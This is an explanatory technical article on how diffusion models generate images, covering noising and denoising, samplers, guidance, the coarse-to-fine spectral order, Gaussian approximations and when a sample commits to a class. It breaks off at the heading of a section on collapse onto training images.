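# How diffusion models build an image over time, and what is understood about it

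## How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model is a type of generative model, a neural network that learns from a large collection of examples to produce new ones of the same kind. Stable Diffusion and DALL-E are well-known diffusion models for images. Generation starts from an array of random numbers, which would look like television static on a screen. The same network runs on this array many times, removing some of the noise each time until a picture remains. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to 2015. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) turned it into a method that produced good pictures, and later image models mostly use variations of that method.

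### Adding noise and learning to remove it

A network can only learn to remove noise from images if the correct answer is available, so training begins by spoiling clean images on purpose. This is the forward process. It takes a clean image x_0 with pixel values between −1 and 1, draws a random number ε for each pixel from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and mixes the two:

x_t = αx_0 + σε

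Here α is the amount of image left and σ is the amount of noise. In the most common set-up, α² + σ² = 1, so the image fades as the noise grows. The formula gives the noisy image at any noise level in one operation, so training takes less compute than it would if noise had to be added bit by bit.

The subscript t is the noise time, which runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. Generation reverses this process, going from t = 1 to t = 0, so the early steps have large t. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 noise levels, so their level 300 corresponds to t = 0.3. Some papers put noise at t = 0 instead, so their t corresponds to 1 − t here. How much of the image remains at a given t depends on the noise schedule. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, α has already dropped to about 0.28 at t = 0.5 and σ is about 0.96, so very little of the image remains. Another schedule can leave far more of the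 image at the same t.

For example, a bright pixel might have x_0 = 0.8, which is about 230 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If α = 0.6, σ = 0.8 and the random draw gives ε = −0.5, the noisy value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.08, close to mid-grey.

A network called the denoiser is trained to undo this. It receives the noisy image and the noise level, and it outputs an estimate of the noise, written ε̂. Each training step picks an image, a noise level and some noise at random, mixes the noise into the image at that level, runs the denoiser on the result, and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between ε̂ and the added noise ε. The denoiser uses the same weights at every noise level.

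Ho and colleagues arrived at this routine partly by trial. They tried having the network predict the clean image directly, but early in their experiments this gave worse samples. They also dropped the weighting of noise levels prescribed by their theory, which improved the FID on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 13.51 to 3.17. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. They attribute the improvement to the simpler loss putting less weight on nearly clean images, where denoising is easy, so that training focuses more on the harder cases.

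An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the image, because one can solve the mixing formula for x_0:

predicted clean image = (x_t − σε̂) / α

If the denoiser estimates the noise in our pixel as −0.4 instead of the true −0.5, the predicted clean value is (0.08 + 0.32) / 0.6, or about 0.67. An error of 0.1 in the noise estimate becomes an error of 0.13 in the pixel. Dividing by α magnifies errors, especially at the noisiest levels, where α is close to zero.

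### The sampling loop

To make a new picture, the sampler (the procedure that calls the denoiser) fills an array with random numbers and treats it as an image at t = 1. It runs the denoiser, computes the predicted clean image, and mixes that prediction with noise at a slightly lower noise level. It then feeds the result back into the denoiser. In the simplest version, the sampler reuses the estimated noise ε̂, so the next image is α′ times the predicted clean image plus σ′ times ε̂, where α′ and σ′ are the values for the new noise level.

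Here is the same pixel over three such steps, with made-up noise estimates and far larger jumps than a real sampler would take:

| α | σ | Noisy value | Noise estimate | Predicted clean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.08 | −0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | −0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.55 | −0.50 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 | none | none |

The pixel's final value of 0.72 is not an error, because the starting array contains no hidden picture in which the pixel is 0.8. The denoiser builds the picture through successive estimates.

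Some samplers add new noise during sampling, and others don't. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) gives the general formula for a step, which has three terms: the predicted clean image, a portion of the estimated noise, and a portion of newly drawn noise. Ho and colleagues' sampler adds new noise. Its formula is written differently, but an appendix to *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) shows that each step amounts to predicting the clean image and then drawing the next noisy image given that prediction.

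Setting the fresh noise to zero makes the sampler deterministic. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced this method, usually called DDIM, in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. It needs no change to training, and they report that it produces good images 10 to 50 times faster than the original sampler, because it can skip most of the noise levels. A deterministic sampler also makes generation easier to study, because the starting noise determines the final image for a fixed prompt. A researcher can rerun the same generation with one thing changed and attribute any difference to that change. With a random sampler, the researcher would have to replay the same random draws at every step or average over many runs.

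### Why early predictions are blurred

The predicted clean image looks blurry at early steps because the model is trained to minimize squared error. When many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average, with each image weighted by its probability. An ideal denoiser outputs this average.

Suppose the pixel in our example can only be 0.8 or −0.8, with both values equally common in the training images. Given the noisy value 0.08, the odds are about 53 to 47 in favour of 0.8. The correct output is the weighted average of the two values, 0.05, which is a mid-grey that no clean pixel has. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, computed the ideal denoiser's output for CIFAR-10 and found that it approaches the average of the whole dataset as the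 noise grows. Even a perfect network would therefore produce blur at an early step, so the blur is not evidence of a weak network.

This also explains why generation takes many steps. A sampler that went directly to the prediction at t = 1 would produce a blurry average of the candidate images. A small step towards that prediction rules out some of the candidates, and the average of those that remain is a little sharper, with large shapes settling before fine detail. In Karras and colleagues' formulation, the image keeps its full strength and only the noise level σ changes. On the deterministic path, the noisy image always moves straight towards the current predicted clean image. A single plain step that halves σ covers half the distance, and the denoiser then runs again and updates the prediction.

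Under a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the final image, even though the model's first prediction is a blur. The prediction is blurry because it averages over every clean image that random noising could have turned into the current array, whereas the sampler will follow only one path from that array. A blurry prediction is therefore not evidence that the final image is still undecided.

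### The score and the velocity

Much of the theory of diffusion models uses neither the noise nor the predicted image but the score. This is the gradient of the log probability of noisy images: the direction in which to change every pixel so that the noisy image becomes more probable. It sounds like a quantity one could never measure, since nobody can write down the probability of a photograph. But the denoiser provides it almost for free. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, give the relation as

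score ≈ −ε̂ / σ

For our pixel this is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The value is positive, so a slightly brighter pixel would make the noisy image more probable. Multiplying the predicted clean value by α, subtracting the noisy value and dividing by σ² gives the same number, (0.40 − 0.08) / 0.64 = 0.5. The relation is exact only for an ideal denoiser. Ho and Salimans point out that an ordinary neural network isn't constrained to output the gradient of any function, so a real model's "score" may not correspond to any probability distribution.

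One can also describe generation as motion, in which a sample follows a velocity field from noise to picture. The field gives every noisy image a velocity, which varies with time. Lai and colleagues treat the denoising, score and flow descriptions as mathematically equivalent views of this process.

Rectified flow is a version of the flow description with a simple mixing rule, x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε. As t goes from 0 to 1, each pixel moves in a straight line from its clean value to its noise value at the constant velocity ε − x_0, and the network learns to predict this velocity, v. The predicted clean image is then x_t − tv. At t = 0.5 our pixel would be at 0.15 with a velocity of −1.3, and 0.15 + 0.5 × 1.3 gives back 0.8. The lines are straight only for the pairs of image and noise used in training. Many of these lines cross at any given point, and the network can only learn their average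 velocity there, so the path it follows when generating an image still bends. Rectified flow also changes the mix of image and noise at a given time. At t = 0.5 the two have equal weights, instead of the earlier 0.28 and 0.96.

### Latents, U-Nets and transformers

So far the noisy array has consisted of pixels, which take a lot of computation to process. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest pixel models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics processor. They observed that most of the information in a digital image is detail that people barely notice, so they ran the diffusion process on compressed images instead. In their method, latent diffusion, a separate network called an autoencoder first learns to compress images into small arrays, or latents, and to turn latents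 back into images. The diffusion model then adds and removes noise only in the latents. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which turns a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels into a 32 by 32 array with four channels, or 48 times fewer numbers. This compression makes generation harder to study, because a half-finished latent is not a picture. To look at one, a researcher must pass it (or, better, the predicted clean latent) through a decoder that was trained on latents of clean images. Some of the fine texture in the result comes from the decoder rather than the denoising steps.

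Denoisers have two main designs. One is the U-Net, a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the whole array. Its first half shrinks the array in stages to a coarse, abstract version at the bottleneck, and its second half enlarges it again. Skip connections carry fine-grained results from the first half directly to the second, which preserves detail that the shrinking would otherwise lose. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, as did nearly everyone else for some years.

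Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. Their model cuts the latent into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a vector of numbers. With 2 by 2 patches, a 32 by 32 latent becomes 256 tokens. A stack of identical blocks (28 in the largest model) processes all the tokens together, and attention in each block lets every token use information from every other token. The number and width of the tokens stay the same throughout, so the model has no bottleneck like the U-Net's. The largest version reached an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, which was lower than that of any earlier diffusion model. Peebles and Xie concluded that the U-Net's built-in structure is not crucial to performance.

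Research on the insides of these models has been slow to follow the move from U-Nets to transformers. *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 81 studies that appeared up to March 2025. Of these, 35 involved Stable Diffusion's U-Net and 4 involved a diffusion transformer, although Stable Diffusion had switched to a transformer with version 3. Findings about a U-Net's bottleneck have no obvious counterpart in transformers.

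### Following the prompt

A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. Rombach and colleagues fed these into the U-Net through cross-attention. At a cross-attention layer, every location in the image array produces a query vector Q, and every word vector produces a key K and a value V. The layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. In words: it compares the location's query with each word's key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and hands the location the weighted average of the values. A location with a high weight on "dog" thus receives mostly the information attached to "dog". The weights for one word, laid out over all locations, form a map that researchers can look at. Such maps need care, because the text encoder has already mixed information between words by this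 point, and the vector for "dog" may carry traces of "brown".

Cross-attention is one of several options. Peebles and Xie, whose models take a class label instead of a sentence, compared four ways of feeding in the label and the noise level. A variant of adaptive layer normalisation worked best. In this variant, the label and noise level together determine how much each block scales and shifts its tokens, and the block treats all its tokens the same way. This variant's FID was nearly half that of the version that added the label as an extra token.

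In practice a denoiser that merely receives the prompt follows it too loosely. An early remedy was to train a separate classifier on noisy images and push each step in the direction that made the classifier more confident. Ho and Salimans found a way to do without it. During training they blank out the label at random for some of the examples, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. For text prompts, as in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), an empty caption serves as the blank. At each step of generation the denoiser runs twice, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

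guided estimate = (1 + w) × ε̂(with prompt) − w × ε̂(without prompt)

This is classifier-free guidance, and w is its strength. At w = 0 the prompt has its ordinary effect. Many papers, including Peebles and Xie's, instead use a scale s = 1 + w, so "no guidance" is s = 1.

Suppose the estimate for our pixel is −0.4 with the prompt and −0.3 without it, which gives predicted clean values of 0.67 and 0.53. With w = 2, the guided estimate is 3 × (−0.4) + 2 × 0.3 = −0.6, and the predicted value rises to 0.93. With w = 3, the predicted value would be 1.07, which is brighter than white.

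According to *Generative Models* (2026), this works better than a separate classifier because a classifier can name the right class while ignoring most of the image, whereas the denoiser's own estimate depends on a probability that covers the image's full structure. But guided samples of the same prompt resemble each other more. The guidance formula comes from the gradient of an imaginary classifier, but Ho and Salimans stress that with real networks such a classifier need not exist. Results about the score of the training distribution therefore do not automatically apply to images generated with strong guidance.

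### Path, function and computation

To understand how a diffusion model makes an image can mean three separate things, and an answer to one may leave the others open.

Some researchers study the path that noisy images or latents take from t = 1 to t = 0. They can do this without examining the network's internals, by saving the predicted clean image at each step, or by altering the noisy image or latent halfway through and seeing what comes out. They can use these methods to study, for example, when an image becomes a cat rather than a dog.

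The denoiser's learned function determines its output for every possible noisy image and noise level. A sampler needs only this function, and Karras and colleagues treat the denoiser as a black box when they compare samplers. We would like to know how close the learned function is to the ideal average, and where it differs. Two networks with completely different internals could compute the same function, and a deterministic sampler would then produce the same picture with either network from the same starting noise.

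Such a pair differs in the computation inside the network. An activation is a number that a layer of the network computes for a given input. Lakhani and colleagues strictly distinguish activations from the noisy images and latents, and complain that the literature uses "latent space" for all of them. A probe is a small model that learns to read some property, such as the depth of the scene, from the activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations or the prompt during generation and observing how the image changes. A sparse autoencoder can suggest what to look for when researchers have no property in mind. It rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

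All of this has to happen at many noise levels. Generating an image in 50 steps with guidance takes 100 runs of the denoiser, and each run produces its own full set of activations.

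## Why large shapes appear before fine detail

Ho and colleagues noticed in their first experiments that large shapes appear before fine detail. When they finished several pictures from the same very noisy intermediate image, the results shared only their large-scale features, while pictures finished from a nearly clean one differed only in fine detail. This order comes mostly from the statistics of photographs and of the noise that training adds to them, rather than from the network learning to sketch first and fill in later.

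### Image spectra and the rising noise

Any image is a sum of waves, patterns of light and dark that repeat across the frame. Waves with a low spatial frequency repeat only a few times and carry broad features, like a bright sky above dark ground. High frequencies carry hair, grass and crisp edges. The Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave, and the square of that strength is its power.

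Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, averaged the spectra of a set of photographs and found that power falls with frequency f roughly as f^(−2.454). The usual exponent for natural images is about −2, and he attributes the difference to man-made objects, which have smoother surfaces. With his exponent, a wave with ten times the frequency has about 1/280 of the power.

Gaussian noise has the same expected power at every frequency. Adding a little of it to a photograph hardly changes the low frequencies but hides the high ones, which are weaker. Adding more hides progressively lower frequencies, so on average, adding noise has much the same effect as blurring. A denoiser that reverses the process recovers the lowest frequencies first.

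Dieleman calculates which frequencies are detectable at each noise level, counting a frequency as detectable when its power exceeds that of the noise. Under rectified flow, the detectable frequencies at noise time t are those with power above (t/(1 − t))². If power falls exactly as the inverse square of frequency, the highest detectable frequency is proportional to (1 − t)/t. It rises ninefold as t falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and ninefold again as t falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

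He describes generation as approximate spectral autoregression. Most language models use autoregression, producing a text one piece at a time, each conditional on the pieces before it. In a diffusion model the pieces would be frequency bands, from coarse to fine. He credits Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin with the first analysis of this kind. The description is approximate because the relation between noise level and frequency holds only on average over many images, and there is a wide zone in which neither signal nor noise clearly dominates. The order depends on the strength of each frequency, not on how low it is. White noise covers frequencies from weakest to strongest, which in recorded speech and music differs from highest to lowest because their average spectrum peaks at around 300 to 400 Hz.

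Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, directly measured the order in which image features appear. They compared a denoiser that receives only the noisy image with one that also receives a feature of the clean image, such as a frequency band. A classical identity says that half the difference between the two denoisers' smallest possible squared errors equals the rate at which the noisy image gains information about the feature as the signal-to-noise ratio rises. When they measured each frequency band of handwritten digits separately, the information gains overlapped heavily because neighbouring bands share information. When they counted only what each band adds to the coarser ones, the overlap mostly disappeared and the bands appeared in order from coarse to fine. They found the same result on CIFAR-10.

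### The Gaussian case

If the data are Gaussian, one can work out the whole process by hand. Wang and Vastola (2024) do this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, using Karras and colleagues' formulation, where only the noise level σ changes. They split the data into principal components, the independent directions along which images vary. One might be overall brightness, and another a faint texture. Each component has its own variance λ, while the noise has variance σ² in every direction.

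λ can be large even though pixel values lie between −1 and 1, since a direction adds up many pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If they all rise and fall together with a standard deviation of 0.18, the variance along that direction is 3,072 × 0.18², or about 100.

Take one direction and subtract the mean. The clean value y has variance λ, and the noisy value is x = y + noise. Suppose the denoiser multiplies x by some number w. Its expected squared error is

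(1 − w)²λ + w²σ²

The first term is the signal lost by shrinking, and the second is the noise let through. The sum is smallest at

w = λ / (λ + σ²)

For Gaussian data, no other denoiser, linear or not, has a smaller error. This rule is the Wiener filter, an old tool from signal processing. Yang, Zhou and colleagues also derived it for a linear diffusion model in *Diffusion Probabilistic Model Made Slim* (2023). At high noise, w is close to 0 and the prediction is almost the mean. As the noise falls, w approaches 1, until the denoiser barely changes the value.

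The rule also gives the sampler's path. On the deterministic path x moves towards the prediction wx, and its rate of change with σ is (x − wx)/σ, which equals xσ/(λ + σ²). The solution is that x shrinks in proportion to

√(λ + σ²)

x shrinks along with the noise while σ² is much larger than λ, then hardly changes once σ² is much smaller than λ. Meanwhile, the prediction grows towards the final value, reaching a fraction √(λ/(λ + σ²)) of that value at noise level σ. The table gives the numbers for a strong direction and a weak one, starting from σ = 80, as Karras and colleagues' sampler does.

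| σ | w, λ = 100 | Fraction of final value, λ = 100 | w, λ = 1 | Fraction of final value, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At σ = 10 the prediction already contains most of the strong component and a tenth of the weak one. The weak component develops in the same way when the noise is ten times lower. In general, a component changes fastest when σ is near √λ, so components emerge in order of decreasing variance. In photographs the strongest components are mostly low frequencies, so large shapes appear first. Wang and Vastola add that in pictures of faces, head orientation, skin colour and background vary more than glasses or hair texture, so they appear earlier.

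The final value along each direction is the starting value times a fixed number. This is true for both faint texture and brightness, but texture takes longer to show up in the prediction.

The same formula gives the effect of a disturbance partway through. Shifting x at σ = 1 by an amount equal to the noise level moves the strong component of the final image by 0.1 of its standard deviation and the weak one by 0.7 of its own. At σ = 10, a shift equal to the noise level moves them by 0.7 and 1.0 standard deviations. Early disturbances therefore change both layout and detail, while late ones change only detail, which agrees with what Ho and colleagues saw.

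### How far the linear model predicts real networks

Photographs are not Gaussian, and a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance produces only blurry pictures. But any bounded cloud of points looks like a Gaussian from far enough away, and heavy noise puts the sampler far from the data. Wang and Vastola's argument for this strictly requires the noise level σ to be much larger than the overall spread of the data, though in practice the approximation still held at lower noise levels.

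They tested the Gaussian formula on three of Karras and colleagues' trained networks, one for CIFAR-10 and two for human and animal faces at 64 by 64 pixels. At noise levels above σ = 1.08, it accounted for more than 99% of the network's score, measured by squared length. This figure slightly overstates how good the formula is, because at high noise the score mostly points towards the mean, so even a crude formula does fairly well.

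Following the whole path is a harder test, because small errors could add up. Wang and Vastola started the network and the formula from the same noise and compared the noisy images as σ fell from 80. The two stayed close until about σ = 1.92 for CIFAR-10 (about 9 of 18 sampling steps) and σ = 4.37 for the faces (about 17 of 40). So for nearly half the steps, the network does approximately what can be computed from the mean and covariance of its training images. The formula's finished pictures matched the network's in colour palette, background, layout and the shading of faces, but not in edges and textures.

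The early network runs are then partly redundant. Wang and Vastola replaced them with a single evaluation of the formula and used the network to continue from the result. On CIFAR-10, this cut the number of runs from 35 to 25, and the FID went from 1.96 to 1.93. On human faces, it cut the number from 79 to 67, and the FID rose from 2.46 to 2.56.

At lower noise, the formula fails because the right correction now depends on which part of the data the sample is near, while the formula uses one fixed multiplier per direction. A mixture of many Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance, fits the networks better. On CIFAR-10, adding Gaussians improved the fit up to about 100, but beyond that the fit got worse at small noise levels. Wang and Vastola say that even the good mixtures are far from perfect near clean images, where the visible detail forms.

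They also did not test the formula's numerical predictions on text-to-image models. A covariance is hard to estimate at high resolution, and a particular prompt may have no training images to estimate it from. For Stable Diffusion, they report only a qualitative match in the order in which features emerge and the shape of the path.

### The order in latent models

Most image models denoise latents, so the argument applies to them only if latents have a similar spectrum, which they seem to. *Correcting Guided Diffusion Trajectories with Spectral Alignment* (2026) fitted power-law curves to the average latent spectra of several image models, and the fits explained over 99% of the variation. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) found a similar decline in power at higher frequencies in the latents of image and video models. Because large shapes appear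 first, its method saves computation by starting at low resolution and increasing the resolution during generation.

In the text-to-image models SDXL and Flux, *Colorful-Noise* (2026) replaced the low frequencies of the starting noise with those of an image to control the colours and coarse structure of the output. This is consistent with large shapes growing out of the low frequencies of the noise.

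However, a fine pattern in a latent may not be fine detail in the picture. According to *Spectrum Matching* (2026), earlier studies found that the latents of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder have too much high-frequency content, some of which carries information about the image's low frequencies. A tidy spectrum in the latents therefore shows that latent frequencies settle in order, but it is weaker evidence about the order in the decoded picture.

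### Is the order necessary?

Under the Gaussian formula, this order disappears if the noise is no longer white and its variance along each direction is σ²λ, proportional to the data's variance λ. The multiplier becomes λ/(λ + σ²λ), or 1/(1 + σ²), which is the same for every direction, so coarse and fine structure emerge together.

Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, trained networks this way. Their process, EqualSNR, gives each frequency noise in proportion to its variance in the training images, so that all frequencies have the same signal-to-noise ratio at every step. They compared it with white noise on three datasets, using ordinary U-Nets. To make the comparison fair, they matched the average signal-to-noise ratio of the two processes at each step, and did so for two different noise schedules. These are the FIDs with 1,000 sampling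 steps (lower is better):

| Dataset | White noise, first schedule | EqualSNR, first schedule | White noise, second schedule | EqualSNR, second schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 17.70 | 15.73 | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| CelebA faces, 64 × 64 | 8.62 | 8.56 | 6.59 | 10.37 |
| LSUN churches, 128 × 128 | 23.22 | 19.80 | 20.09 | 24.05 |

Falck and colleagues describe performance as on a par, which is fair overall, but the results vary a good deal. White noise is clearly better for faces and churches under the second schedule, and EqualSNR is better for churches under the first. With only 50 steps, EqualSNR scores better in five of the six comparisons. The models are also fairly weak, so small differences between them may not carry over to better ones. For comparison, Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, using a slightly different version of the metric. Still, models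 without the coarse-to-fine order plainly learn to make images of similar quality, even with a U-Net, whose downsampling suits white noise because it discards the high frequencies where that noise dominates.

EqualSNR's advantage was clearer in fine detail. Falck and colleagues used a very simple classifier to tell generated images from real ones, based on two numbers summarising the high frequencies of each image. It was right 62 to 65% of the time for white-noise models and about 52% of the time for EqualSNR, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In another test, the training images had 46 to 50 white dots on a black background. The white-noise model produced too many dots on average, while EqualSNR got the number right.

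Falck and colleagues attribute this to the size of the steps. Ho and colleagues' sampler draws each slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian, which is accurate only if each step of the forward process adds little noise compared with the signal. When a high frequency is weak, a single step of white noise can be large compared with it. For example, if a value is always close to −1 or 1 and one step adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, a noisy value of 0 came from near −1 or near 1, and almost never from in between. No single Gaussian describes those two clusters. For CIFAR-10, Falck and colleagues found that the mismatch between the Gaussian and the true distribution was about 60 times larger at a high frequency than at a low one. With EqualSNR, the two mismatches were nearly equal.

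Two other studies also attribute the late appearance of fine detail to white noise. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that white noise forces fine detail to form in a few late steps, and that this contributes to the "airbrushed" look of many generated images. *Flicker-DDPM* (2026) tracked the spectrum over 500 steps of a white-noise model and found that high frequencies stayed near their initial noise level until after step 350. The paper's own model starts instead from noise that already has the spectrum of the data.

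Others see the order as useful. *Show the Signal, Hide the Noise* (2026) also identifies a problem with white noise, which is that a pixel-space denoiser spends capacity on frequencies where there is nothing yet to recover. It keeps white noise but hides those frequencies from the network, which makes the order stricter. Dieleman thinks the order helps explain why diffusion works so well for images. Each noise level corresponds roughly to a band of frequencies, so weighting the noise levels in training also weights the bands, and can favour those to which human eyes are most sensitive. In *Shaping Inductive Bias in Diffusion Models through Frequency-Based Noise Control*, Jiralerspong, Earnshaw and colleagues (2025) found that different datasets do best with different frequency patterns in the noise, which suggests that no single order suits every dataset.

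The coarse-to-fine order is therefore a by-product of combining white noise with the spectrum of images, and a diffusion model can work without it. But the largest images Falck and colleagues used were 128 by 128 pixels, and their models took no text prompts, so a large text-to-image model might still benefit from the order.

### What frequency leaves open

None of this explains why a picture shows a cat rather than a dog. A power spectrum records how strong each wave is but not where its crests lie, so a cat and a dog on the same sofa could have nearly identical spectra. The Gaussian model has no categories either. Its final image is a linear function of the starting noise, so noise halfway between two starting points gives a picture halfway between the two results. A model that produces either a cat or a dog has to do something nonlinear at some point during generation, when the kind of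 image is settled.

Pan and colleagues' measurements do not support a general rule that information about the kind of object comes early, even though it might seem coarse. They applied their method to ImageNet with three features: the class label, a mask of the area the object covers, and a map of its edges. In a model working on pixels, information about the mask arrived earlier and more strongly than information about the class. Of the three kinds of latent they also tested, only RAE gave a clean order of class, then mask, then edges. The results depend partly on the order in which they added the features, because each feature is credited only with information that the earlier ones lack. But they used the same order for all four models, and the timing still differed.

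## When a generation commits to one kind of image

A diffusion model needs a nonlinear denoiser to commit to either a cat or a dog. The simplest data that require such a denoiser have just two possible values.

### Two possible values

Suppose every clean value is −1 or +1, with equal probability, and only the noise level σ changes during sampling, as in Karras and colleagues' formulation. Ambrogioni (2023), in *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models*, uses this example to connect diffusion models with the physics of magnets. Given a noisy value x, the odds of +1 against −1 are e^(2x/σ²) to 1. The ideal denoiser outputs the average of the two values, weighted by these odds:

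predicted clean value = tanh(x/σ²)

The function tanh is S-shaped. It is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and +1.

When x = 0.2 and σ = 2, the prediction is tanh(0.05), or about 0.05. This is closer to zero than x is, so the sampler moves x towards zero. At σ = 0.5, the prediction for the same x is tanh(0.8), or about 0.66, so the sampler moves x towards +1. For x near zero, the direction switches at σ = 1, where the slope of the prediction at zero is 1.

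Physicists describe this with an energy, which is minus the log probability of the noisy value. Probable values lie in valleys, and the score points downhill. For the two-value data,

energy = x²/(2σ²) − log cosh(x/σ²) + constant

This curve has a single valley at x = 0 when σ is above 1. The bottom of the valley becomes flat at σ = 1, and at lower σ it rises into a hill with a valley on each side. The two valleys lie at about ±0.70 when σ = 0.9 and almost at ±1 when σ = 0.5. This split is an example of symmetry breaking, because the curve is still symmetric but each sample ends up on only one side.

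A deterministic sampler never carries x across zero in this example, so the sign of the starting value already determines the result. The effect of a disturbance, however, changes at σ = 1. A path that is at 0.2 when σ = 2 shrinks to about 0.15 by σ = 1 and then grows towards 1, and a small disturbance shrinks and grows with it. If the sampler adds noise at every step, the pull towards the middle cancels most of the early noise, and the valleys confine the late noise. The noise it adds near σ = 1 therefore has the most influence on which value comes out.

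### Testing whether the class survives

A forward-backward experiment can locate the same change in a real model, even though nobody can plot the energy of a photograph over thousands of pixels. The researcher takes an image of a known class, adds noise up to level t, denoises it, and checks whether the result still belongs to that class. For the two-value data, one can calculate the outcome with an ideal denoiser, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

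| σ | Same value returns, sampler adds noise | Same value returns, deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 1 | 78% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 98% |

The change is gradual, and any threshold measured in such an experiment depends on the sampler as well as the model and the data.

Some researchers use a variant called cloning, in which they stop a generation partway, copy the noisy image, finish both copies with independent noise, and check whether the results share a class. With an ideal denoiser and a sampler that adds noise, cloning and the forward-backward experiment give the same probability of a shared class, because both compare two clean images drawn independently from those that could have produced the same noisy image. Cloning doesn't work with a deterministic sampler, because the copies come out identical. Li and Chen (2024) point out in *Critical windows* that the forward-backward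 experiment still works with such a sampler, because it adds random noise to the clean image.

### From two values to two classes of image

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) first applied symmetry breaking to diffusion models in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*. Using the formulation in which the image fades as the noise grows, they found that the two-value example splits at α = 0.64, where the noise is about 1.19 times as strong as the image. This differs from σ = 1 because their energy describes the full average motion of a noise-adding sampler, not just the probability of the noisy value. The exact moment of the split therefore depends on how it is defined, even in the simplest example. They also proved that a split must occur for any finite dataset whose images average to zero and all have the same overall strength.

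To look for the split in trained networks, they skipped the early steps and started the sampler at a lower noise level, again from random numbers. As they moved the start later, the FID on five image datasets stayed roughly constant up to some point and then rose sharply. Starting late from a suitable Gaussian also helped samplers with very few steps. With five deterministic steps on CIFAR-10, it lowered the FID from 44.61 to 26.36. This is weak evidence about when the class is settled, because Wang and Vastola's Gaussian formula, which has no classes, also predicts that the early steps are replaceable.

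Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, directly tested how a sampler chooses between two classes. In their theory, a noise-adding sampler first moves almost at random, with both classes still possible. It commits to one class at a transition called speciation, then builds an image of that class. If the denoiser is ideal for a finite training set, the sampler commits to one particular training image at a later transition called collapse.

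They predict speciation from the covariance of the data. When the two classes differ strongly enough, the difference between them is the largest principal component, with variance Λ. Speciation then happens when the noise is about as strong as this component, at σ ≈ √Λ. In the Gaussian formula, a component of variance Λ emerges at the same noise level. For the two-value data, Λ is 1, which gives σ = 1 again.

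The table shows their predictions for five datasets, each reduced to two classes. The last two columns convert their results to α, the amount of image left, and to noise time on Ho and colleagues' schedule.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Λ | α at speciation | Noise time t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 | 768 | 3.05 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| MNIST digits | 1,024 | 7.66 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 12.11 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
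| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

Larger images commit at earlier steps, when the noise level is higher. Between the two ImageNet rows, the number of pixels grows fourfold, and so does Λ, because the difference between the classes adds up over more pixels. Doubling an image's width and height therefore doubles the noise level at which speciation happens.

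Biroli and colleagues trained a U-Net on each dataset and ran the cloning test, using a separate classifier to judge the results. The chance that two clones shared a class went from 50% at high noise to 100% at low noise. When they divided time by the predicted speciation time, the curves for all five datasets nearly coincided. For Gaussian classes, they place speciation at the point where clones agree about 77.5% of the time, which exactly matches the agreement at σ = 1 in the two-value example.

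### Collapse onto one training image

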